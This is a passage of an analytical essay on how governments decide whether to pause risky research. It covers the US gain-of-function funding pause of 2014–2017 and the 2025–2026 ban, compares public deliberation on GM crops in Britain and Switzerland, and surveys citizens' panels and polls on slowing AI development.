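NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The U.S. Government (2014) said that affected work under contract had stopped and that researchers with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told the *New York Times* in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The other 11 had to wait for the new policy.

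### The case against the pause

The board met five days after the announcement, and several researchers told it that the pause would harm public health. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, who worked at a World Health Organization centre that helps choose flu strains for vaccines, said the White House had hoped to spare seasonal vaccine work but had failed, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014). The pause covered studies of how flu viruses escape vaccines, which researchers needed to design better vaccines. An executive from the drug company BioCryst warned that if the definition also covered routine tests for drug resistance, nobody could develop antiviral drugs under the existing rules.

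Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who was leaving the board, opposed moratoriums altogether. He argued that they weaken a field by driving researchers out and taking away their tools. He believed that without the H5N1 experiments, scientists could have learned the same things only from an actual pandemic.

These warnings had some basis. The later risk and benefit assessment found that experiments to make seasonal vaccine strains grow better had benefits no other method could provide. NIH's ten exceptions also suggest that the pause originally covered too much. Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the assessment, said that some researchers, unsure whether the pause applied to them, stopped work it may never have covered.

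Others at the meeting thought the pause was justified. Tom Inglesby, who ran a health security centre, said the benefits might not warrant such extraordinary risks. But Daniel Perez, a virologist, argued that people might die for lack of a vaccine, whereas nobody had died from a flu virus released by a laboratory. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who was also leaving the board, had already told the meeting that the H1N1 flu of the late 1970s came from a laboratory. Many scientists think it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, so Perez's claim was at best uncertain. According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the microbiologist David Relman argued at a workshop that December that other experiments could almost always provide the essential knowledge.

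### The board's question and its members

Officials asked the board to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits, and to recommend "a conceptual approach to the evaluation of proposed GOF studies". The wording leans towards judging studies one at a time, much as the academies' commission on genome editing had to describe a pathway to clinical use. But the board could still recommend a ban, and officials said members could look beyond the three viruses. The board also adopted a principle that it would consider whether some studies should not take place "under any circumstances".

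Eleven founding members retired at the October meeting and eleven new ones joined, replacing nearly half the board just as its most important review began. The board lost much of its experience of the 2012 dispute. The change did not clearly favour either side, although its timing looked suspicious. Among those leaving, Osterholm and Relman had pressed for more caution, while Casadevall was one of the strongest opponents of the pause.

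NIH had a more obvious conflict of interest. It was the main funder of the research, and its science policy office administered the board, managed the review and supervised the outside contractors. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has long argued that an agency should not oversee research it funds. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University epidemiologist who supported gain-of-function research, told the board that universities could have conflicts too. He wanted a second review by a government group with broader expertise.

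Board members had to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. Studies of drug committees suggest that financial ties change individual votes more often than final decisions. But NIH itself had an interest in the research and controlled the process, and the rules could not remove that conflict. Counting the members with conflicts would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Trying to measure the risk

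Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, showed the board how large the danger might be. He estimated that each year of work in a high-containment laboratory carried a 0.2 percent chance of infecting a worker, and that such an infection had a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the low figures gives:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Lipsitch assumed that a pandemic would infect at least 24 percent of the world's 7 billion people. If it killed 1 percent of those infected, about 17 million people would die. The expected toll would then be roughly 1,700 deaths for each year one laboratory did this work. He noted that vaccines and extra precautions could lower the probability.

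In a 2015 reply, Fouchier calculated that work like his would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch's low figure of 1 in 10,000 a year is more than three million times as high, mostly because Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's precautions would prevent nearly all infections. Neither man had good data on accidents with such viruses.

NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the question independently. According to *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), the firm spent eight months comparing modified viruses with natural ones. It estimated how much a modification would change the risk from an accident because there was too little evidence to estimate the absolute risk.

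Relative risks can be misleading because a modification that makes an accident ten times as dangerous may still be acceptable if the original danger was tiny. They also depend on what is being compared. Gryphon initially compared modified pandemic flu with the 1918 virus, which is so dangerous that hardly any change could make it much worse. The NSABB working group discusses this problem in its draft *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

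The larger weakness was in the analysis of benefits. Gryphon described the benefits of the research and examined safer alternatives, but did not estimate how likely the benefits were or how much they would matter. The working group therefore concluded that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit" was possible for a proposed project. After more than a year of work, officials still could not calculate whether a permanent halt would prevent more deaths than it caused.

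NIH also commissioned an ethics paper from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. Selgelid (2016) observes that earlier debates focused on the misuse of research, while this one was equally about accidents. He proposes judging studies on a scale of acceptability, using principles such as keeping risks proportionate to benefits and distributing both fairly.

The working group also considered maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which would usually mean not doing a dangerous experiment. The group objected that this rule would block almost all new technologies, because any of them could conceivably end badly. It preferred an adaptive approach, in which officials set rules, collect evidence and revise the rules accordingly.

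### Did the board consider a ban?

The board considered banning some studies. In its final findings, from May 2016, it said that some research "should not be conducted" because the potential benefits do not justify the risks. But it did not recommend a list of forbidden experiments. Its working group thought that even the most worrying studies could generally go ahead with proper review and precautions, and that principles would adapt to new research better than a list.

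The board defined the worrying studies as those likely to create a germ that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended eight conditions for funding them, including that there was no safer and equally effective way to answer the question and that the germ could arise naturally. The board advised against funding any proposal that failed even one condition, which could prohibit individual experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

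By then the board had discussed the subject at six public meetings, and the National Academies had held two public workshops. Supporters and opponents of the research spoke at length, and the board published its drafts. Most of the process easily passes the checks for a serious hearing. The weakest part was the evidence on restraint. Gryphon studied alternatives to the experiments, but nobody fully estimated what would be lost under a permanent ban. The board did give a reason for preferring principles to a list, but only briefly.

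In January 2017 the White House issued guidance based largely on this advice. On 19 December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted its own version and NIH lifted the pause. Under the HHS framework, known as P3CO, a committee of government experts reviewed the riskiest proposals before they could be funded. The board had also advised the government to consider ways to oversee private research, but P3CO covered only work that HHS funded.

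### Reviews behind closed doors

By early 2023 the new committee had reviewed only three projects. It approved two of them in 2018, one involving Kawaoka and the other Fouchier, but the public didn't learn of the approvals until *Science* reported them in February 2019. Lipsitch and Inglesby then complained in the *Washington Post* that the government had not published its reasons or named the reviewers. HHS officials replied that the reviews contained confidential information from grant proposals.

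Three projects in five years might mean that scientists seldom propose such dangerous work, or that officials were not recognising it. NIH staff decided which proposals to send to the committee, so a project they considered safe never reached it.

In 2016, during the earlier funding pause, NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan, China, through the American group EcoHealth Alliance. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one of the modified viruses had made mice sicker than the original virus had, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. But the case showed how much depended on predicting an experiment's results in advance.

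The board reviewed the framework after the pandemic began. It made 13 recommendations in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress. It wanted the framework to cover a wider range of germs and to end some exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the board also found wide gaps in oversight and little public knowledge of privately funded research.

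In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a stricter policy, to take effect a year later. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would need special review, though fewer than officials had first proposed. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

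### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Officials had 120 days under the order to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than 14 months.

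Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts feared that its vague wording could stop useful, low-risk research. Their concern soon looked reasonable. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, states that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics of the suspensions point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2014 pause had covered about half as many projects, all on airborne viruses that could plausibly cause a pandemic.

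The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review research that might fall under the ban. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

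In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It is broader than anything the board recommended in 2016, because it is not limited to germs that could cause a human pandemic. But it leaves much to case-by-case judgement. Officials must decide whether a risk is "substantial" and whether the possible harm is serious enough. According to a footnote, they must also weigh the benefits of research that leads to drugs or vaccines.

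Scientists who had disagreed about the earlier policies agreed in criticising the wording. Lipsitch said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping research in several of the broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

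The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the reviews. The government gave two different deadlines for the guidance, 17 November 2026 (120 days after the policy's release) and 16 January 2027 (180 days after). No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December.

### Deliberation after a pause, and a ban by order

The White House imposed both stops without a vote in Congress or a prior public debate. In 2014 officials paused funding and asked the board what the policy should be. In 2025, by contrast, the president had already decided that the government should end dangerous research, and agencies had to work out which research counted as dangerous.

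| Check | Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Order and ban, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An official document names a ban | Yes, the board considered banning some studies | Yes, the government adopted one |
| Officials commission evidence | Gryphon's assessment and Selgelid's ethics paper | The policy cites no new assessment |
| People on both sides can present their case | Six board meetings and two workshops, all public | The order required no public hearings |
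| The advisers can recommend for or against it | Yes | Agencies had to carry out the order |
| Decision-makers publish reasons | Yes for the policy, seldom for individual projects | A general statement that some risks outweigh benefits |

In 2026, NIH consulted the public on a separate policy, its new laboratory safety rules. It held six regional listening sessions before drafting the rules. It then gave people two months to comment on the draft (NIH, 2026). The agency could evidently run a consultation on dangerous research, but the ban on funding reached it as an instruction from the president.

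Like Trump's order, the 2014 pause took effect at once, which is valuable if an accident could happen at any time. The government could therefore deliberate while the research was stopped. Trump's order skipped that deliberation but did not produce settled rules sooner. Researchers were still waiting to learn how agencies would apply the ban nineteen months after the order, whereas the board had finished its assessment and voted on its advice by the same point in the 2014 pause.

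## Does a full hearing change the decision?

In June and July 2003, people in Britain held more than 600 public meetings about genetically modified (GM) crops. The government sponsored this debate, called "GM Nation?", before deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who were the debate's official evaluators, record that the government promised to consider lay people's views as well as expert advice. Unlike Canada's later consultation on AI, the debate was about whether to use the technology at all, so it is a good test of whether asking the public that question changes what a government does.

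### Britain's debate on GM crops

A steering board independent of ministers ran the debate, according to Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament. The Five Year Freeze, a campaign for a moratorium on GM crops, had a seat on the board, according to GMWatch's *GM debate results due*. Workshops with members of the public had first set the framework for the debate, according to the Open University, so officials did not choose the issues alone. Anyone could then go to a meeting and fill in a feedback form.

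The board received 36,557 forms. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54 percent of respondents never wanted GM crops in Britain. Another 18 percent would accept them only if they could not contaminate other crops, and 13 percent wanted more research first. In *The politics of GM in the UK*, Greenpeace puts firm opposition at 86 percent. That is close to the three groups combined, but more than a third of the people in those groups had named a condition that might change their minds. According to Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops*, those who did not reject GM crops outright wanted "varying periods of delay", which is closer to a moratorium than to a ban.

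Public meetings attract people with strong views, so as a check the board recruited 77 people who had not been active in the debate and put them in ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, with about two weeks in between for members to look into the subject. They started out less hostile than the people who sent in forms. By the second meeting they were more willing to accept some benefits, for instance in developing countries, but more worried about the risks. The board concluded that attitudes hardened as people learned more.

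### The decision of 2004

Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was "only a camouflage". Environment Secretary Margaret Beckett announced the decision on 9 March 2004. She saw no scientific case for banning all GM crops or for approving all of them, and she decided separately on each of three crops that scientists had tested on British farms.

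| GM crop | Effect on farm wildlife, compared with the ordinary crop | Government's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Better | Approve, with conditions | The manufacturer withdrew it |
| Beet | Worse | Oppose growing it as in the trials | No commercial growing |
| Spring oilseed rape | Worse | Oppose growing it as in the trials | No commercial growing |

Beckett's decisions matched the field trial results exactly. If she had followed the feedback forms, she would have rejected all three crops. The trials measured only how the weedkillers used with each crop affected wildlife, so they provided no evidence on the public's worries about health or corporate power.

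The debate may have influenced the conditions. Beckett wanted rules to keep GM and other harvests apart, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money through contamination. This addressed the main worry of the 18 percent, though a cautious government might have imposed similar rules anyway.

Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped its plans to sell it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British supermarkets had also been removing GM ingredients from their own products since the late 1990s, so the market looked poor. Bayer's commercial decision gave opponents what they wanted in practice, and the debate contributed to it only to the extent that it made the conditions stricter or customers warier.

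In *Conduct of the GM public debate*, a House of Commons committee called the debate "an opportunity missed", partly because the government's economic review, its scientific review and the trial results all came out too late to inform the meetings. The trial results, which decided the matter, appeared in October, after the debate had ended.

### Switzerland's moratorium

In Switzerland, campaigners who collect 100,000 signatures (about 2 percent of voters) within 18 months can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote through a procedure called the citizens' initiative. The government may recommend rejecting the amendment, and parliament may offer a rival text, but neither can keep a valid proposal off the ballot. In the agenda-setter model, this ends the ministry's monopoly on proposals. To pass, an initiative needs a majority of votes both nationally and in most cantons, the Swiss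 equivalent of states.

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters and every canton approved a five-year moratorium on GM plants and animals in farming. The government and parliament had recommended rejecting it. But in 1998 voters had rejected, by two to one, a much stricter initiative that would have banned GM animals and any release of GM organisms into the environment. The moratorium covers commercial growing but not field trials or the sale of GM food, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

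Voters approved the moratorium for five years, but parliament has since extended it five times. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) proposed the first extension, to 2013, to gain time for developing "scientific principles". Later extensions ran to 2017, 2021 and 2025. In June 2025 parliament extended it to the end of 2030, which will bring its total length to 25 years.

The Swiss parliament extended the country's moratorium on GM crops even after a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from GM plants as such. By 2015 the government was giving other reasons for the moratorium, including protecting farmers who avoid GM crops and preserving consumers' freedom of choice, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. The moratorium had an end date but no safety test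 for lifting it, so parliament could keep renewing it for reasons that had little to do with safety.

After 2005 politicians regained some control of the agenda because they could extend the moratorium by ordinary law. Opponents could have forced a national vote on an extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but no such vote has taken place. In 2024 a committee of the upper house proposed extending the moratorium by only two years while officials prepared a separate law on newer methods such as gene editing. AgroPages reports that campaigners had just launched another initiative for strict rules. In March 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 for a five-year extension, according to Keystone-SDA's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025).

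Neither British nor Swiss farmers grow GM crops commercially. The lasting effect of Switzerland's popular vote was to make a moratorium the default. In 2023 the British government got a law through Parliament that exempts many gene-edited plants in England from the GM rules. Swiss ministers who want a similar exemption must first deal with the moratorium.

Canada has no national procedure like this, but British Columbia has a weaker one. Campaigners there have 90 days to collect signatures from 10 percent of voters in every electoral district. If they succeed, the legislature must consider their bill or the province must hold a vote. The Vancouver parents who want a halt to AI in schools could try it.

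### Citizens' panels on AI

No government appears to have asked a randomly selected panel whether to pause AI. The closest thing is an assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them volunteered for the assembly. The organisers then drew 40 members by weighted lottery so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

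The members chose their own issues over four days, so they could have proposed a pause. They wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", yet none of their 20 proposals would slow it down. They asked for a federal AI office, steady research funding, a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label for work made by people. They came closest to non-deployment in their preamble, where they wanted limits on AI systems' power to decide by themselves and wanted everyone to keep "the choice of whether or not to use AI".

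This suggests that people with a free choice of subject do not necessarily demand a halt. But the EPFL AI Center organised the event and supplied its main expert, Marcel Salathé, and the published programme lists no advocate of a pause. One of the members' proposals names EPFL among the possible recipients of research money. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel pushed, but they may not have noticed that an argument they had never heard was missing. The organisers offered the proposals as a basis for political debate, so politicians were free to ignore them.

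Other panels had narrower subjects. In 2023, 40 randomly selected Americans met by video for eight days to discuss AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that they thought a system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". That view could justify refusing an accurate system, but Zhang describes no call for a pause or official response.

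In October 2025 Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers questions after studying and discussing a subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not deliberate. The participants discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as jobs and housing. They were not asked to discuss the pace of AI development.

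AI companies have also consulted the public, mostly about how their products should behave. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and a partner asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a chatbot. It also describes forums at which Meta asked people about chatbots' transparency and use of data. Landemore wants the public to be asked what AI should never be allowed to do, and adds that only public authorities can give such an exercise official standing and promise to act on the results.

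Deliberation has moved opinion in different directions. Members of the British GM groups became more worried, while the Swiss assembly's members said they viewed AI more favourably afterwards. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about particular uses. People who hear mainly about useful applications may well react differently from people who hear about accidents.

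In France, a citizens' assembly did recommend a moratorium on a technology. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 people, drawn by lot, to propose climate measures, and promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". In June 2020 they proposed 149 measures, including a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until officials had assessed the effects on health and the climate. Macron dismissed the idea that September with a remark about the Amish, and the government began auctioning 5G frequencies two weeks later.

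That precedent is a problem for the most ambitious plan for AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. It argues that rivals would slow down if they could verify one another's restraint and had a witness they all trusted. An assembly might earn that trust, but the US and Chinese governments could still treat its advice as Macron treated the 5G proposal.

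### Polls on slowing AI

American polls show wide support for slowing AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Earlier that month, half of voters said AI was moving too fast in a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, one of the state legislators who called for pacing (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Common Dreams reports the results of a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders–Casar bill.

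| Poll, September 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| For Bores's organisation | 1,502 registered voters | The speed of AI development | Half say too fast |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

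Slightly more people supported the bill than said AI is developing too fast. The gap was larger among Republicans, with 63 percent supporting the bill and 54 percent calling the pace too fast. Some people apparently support a pause even though the pace of AI development does not bother them. One likely reason is that the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a person might agree mainly because of the ban. Another is that the pause would last only until a regulator had set safety rules, which sounds milder than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

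Wording cannot explain all of these differences, because the polls also had different samples and dates. The two questions about speed gave results about 14 points apart, and the AP-NORC interviews took place after Amodei and Altman called for pacing. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by asking random halves of one sample the same question, but telling only one half that China might not stop. AP-NORC asked about competition with China separately, and slightly less than half of adults considered it highly important, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

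Majorities like these put little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other things. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last of 13 issues. That helps to explain why potential Democratic presidential candidates avoided saying whether they supported a pause when Axios asked them (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

### Organised opponents and random selection

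Critics often object that open consultations attract organised opponents. Someone who wants GM crops banned has more reason to spend an evening at a meeting than someone who doesn't mind them. The Commons committee concluded that GM Nation? had mostly reached people who already held views on the subject.

To check, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home just after the debate. Only 36 percent opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85 percent of the sample thought people knew too little about long-term health effects, but 45 percent thought GM crops could benefit consumers.

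A short calculation shows how little self-selection it takes to produce such a gap. Let *p* be the share of the public that opposes a technology, and suppose opponents are *r* times as likely as everyone else to take part. Their share of the participants is then:

*s* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 36 percent, *s* reaches 54 percent when *r* is about 2.1, so British opponents would have needed to be only about twice as likely as other people to fill in a form. This is a rough estimate, because the 54 percent figure was about growing GM crops and the 36 percent figure was about GM food.

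Random selection should bring *r* closer to 1, because an organised group cannot send its members, but it does not remove the problem, because people can decline. About 8 to 13 percent of those invited to citizens' assemblies typically accept, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). At EPFL, 177 people volunteered from 7,000 addresses, or 2.5 percent. They were more likely than other respondents to have a degree (49 against 44 percent) and less likely to be on the political right (7 against 11 percent).

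EPFL's weighted lottery partly corrected these differences, but the organisers did not balance the group by attitude to AI. They could have, because their questionnaire had asked about it. Of the respondents, 37 percent felt positive about AI, 31 percent negative and 30 percent neutral, so a panel of 40 in the same proportions would have about 15 people who felt positive, 12 negative and 12 neutral. If a panel is not balanced in this way, a government that dislikes its advice can blame the selection, whichever way the panel leans.

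Under the Swiss initiative, by contrast, an organised minority of opponents can put a moratorium on the ballot, but must then persuade a majority of those who vote.
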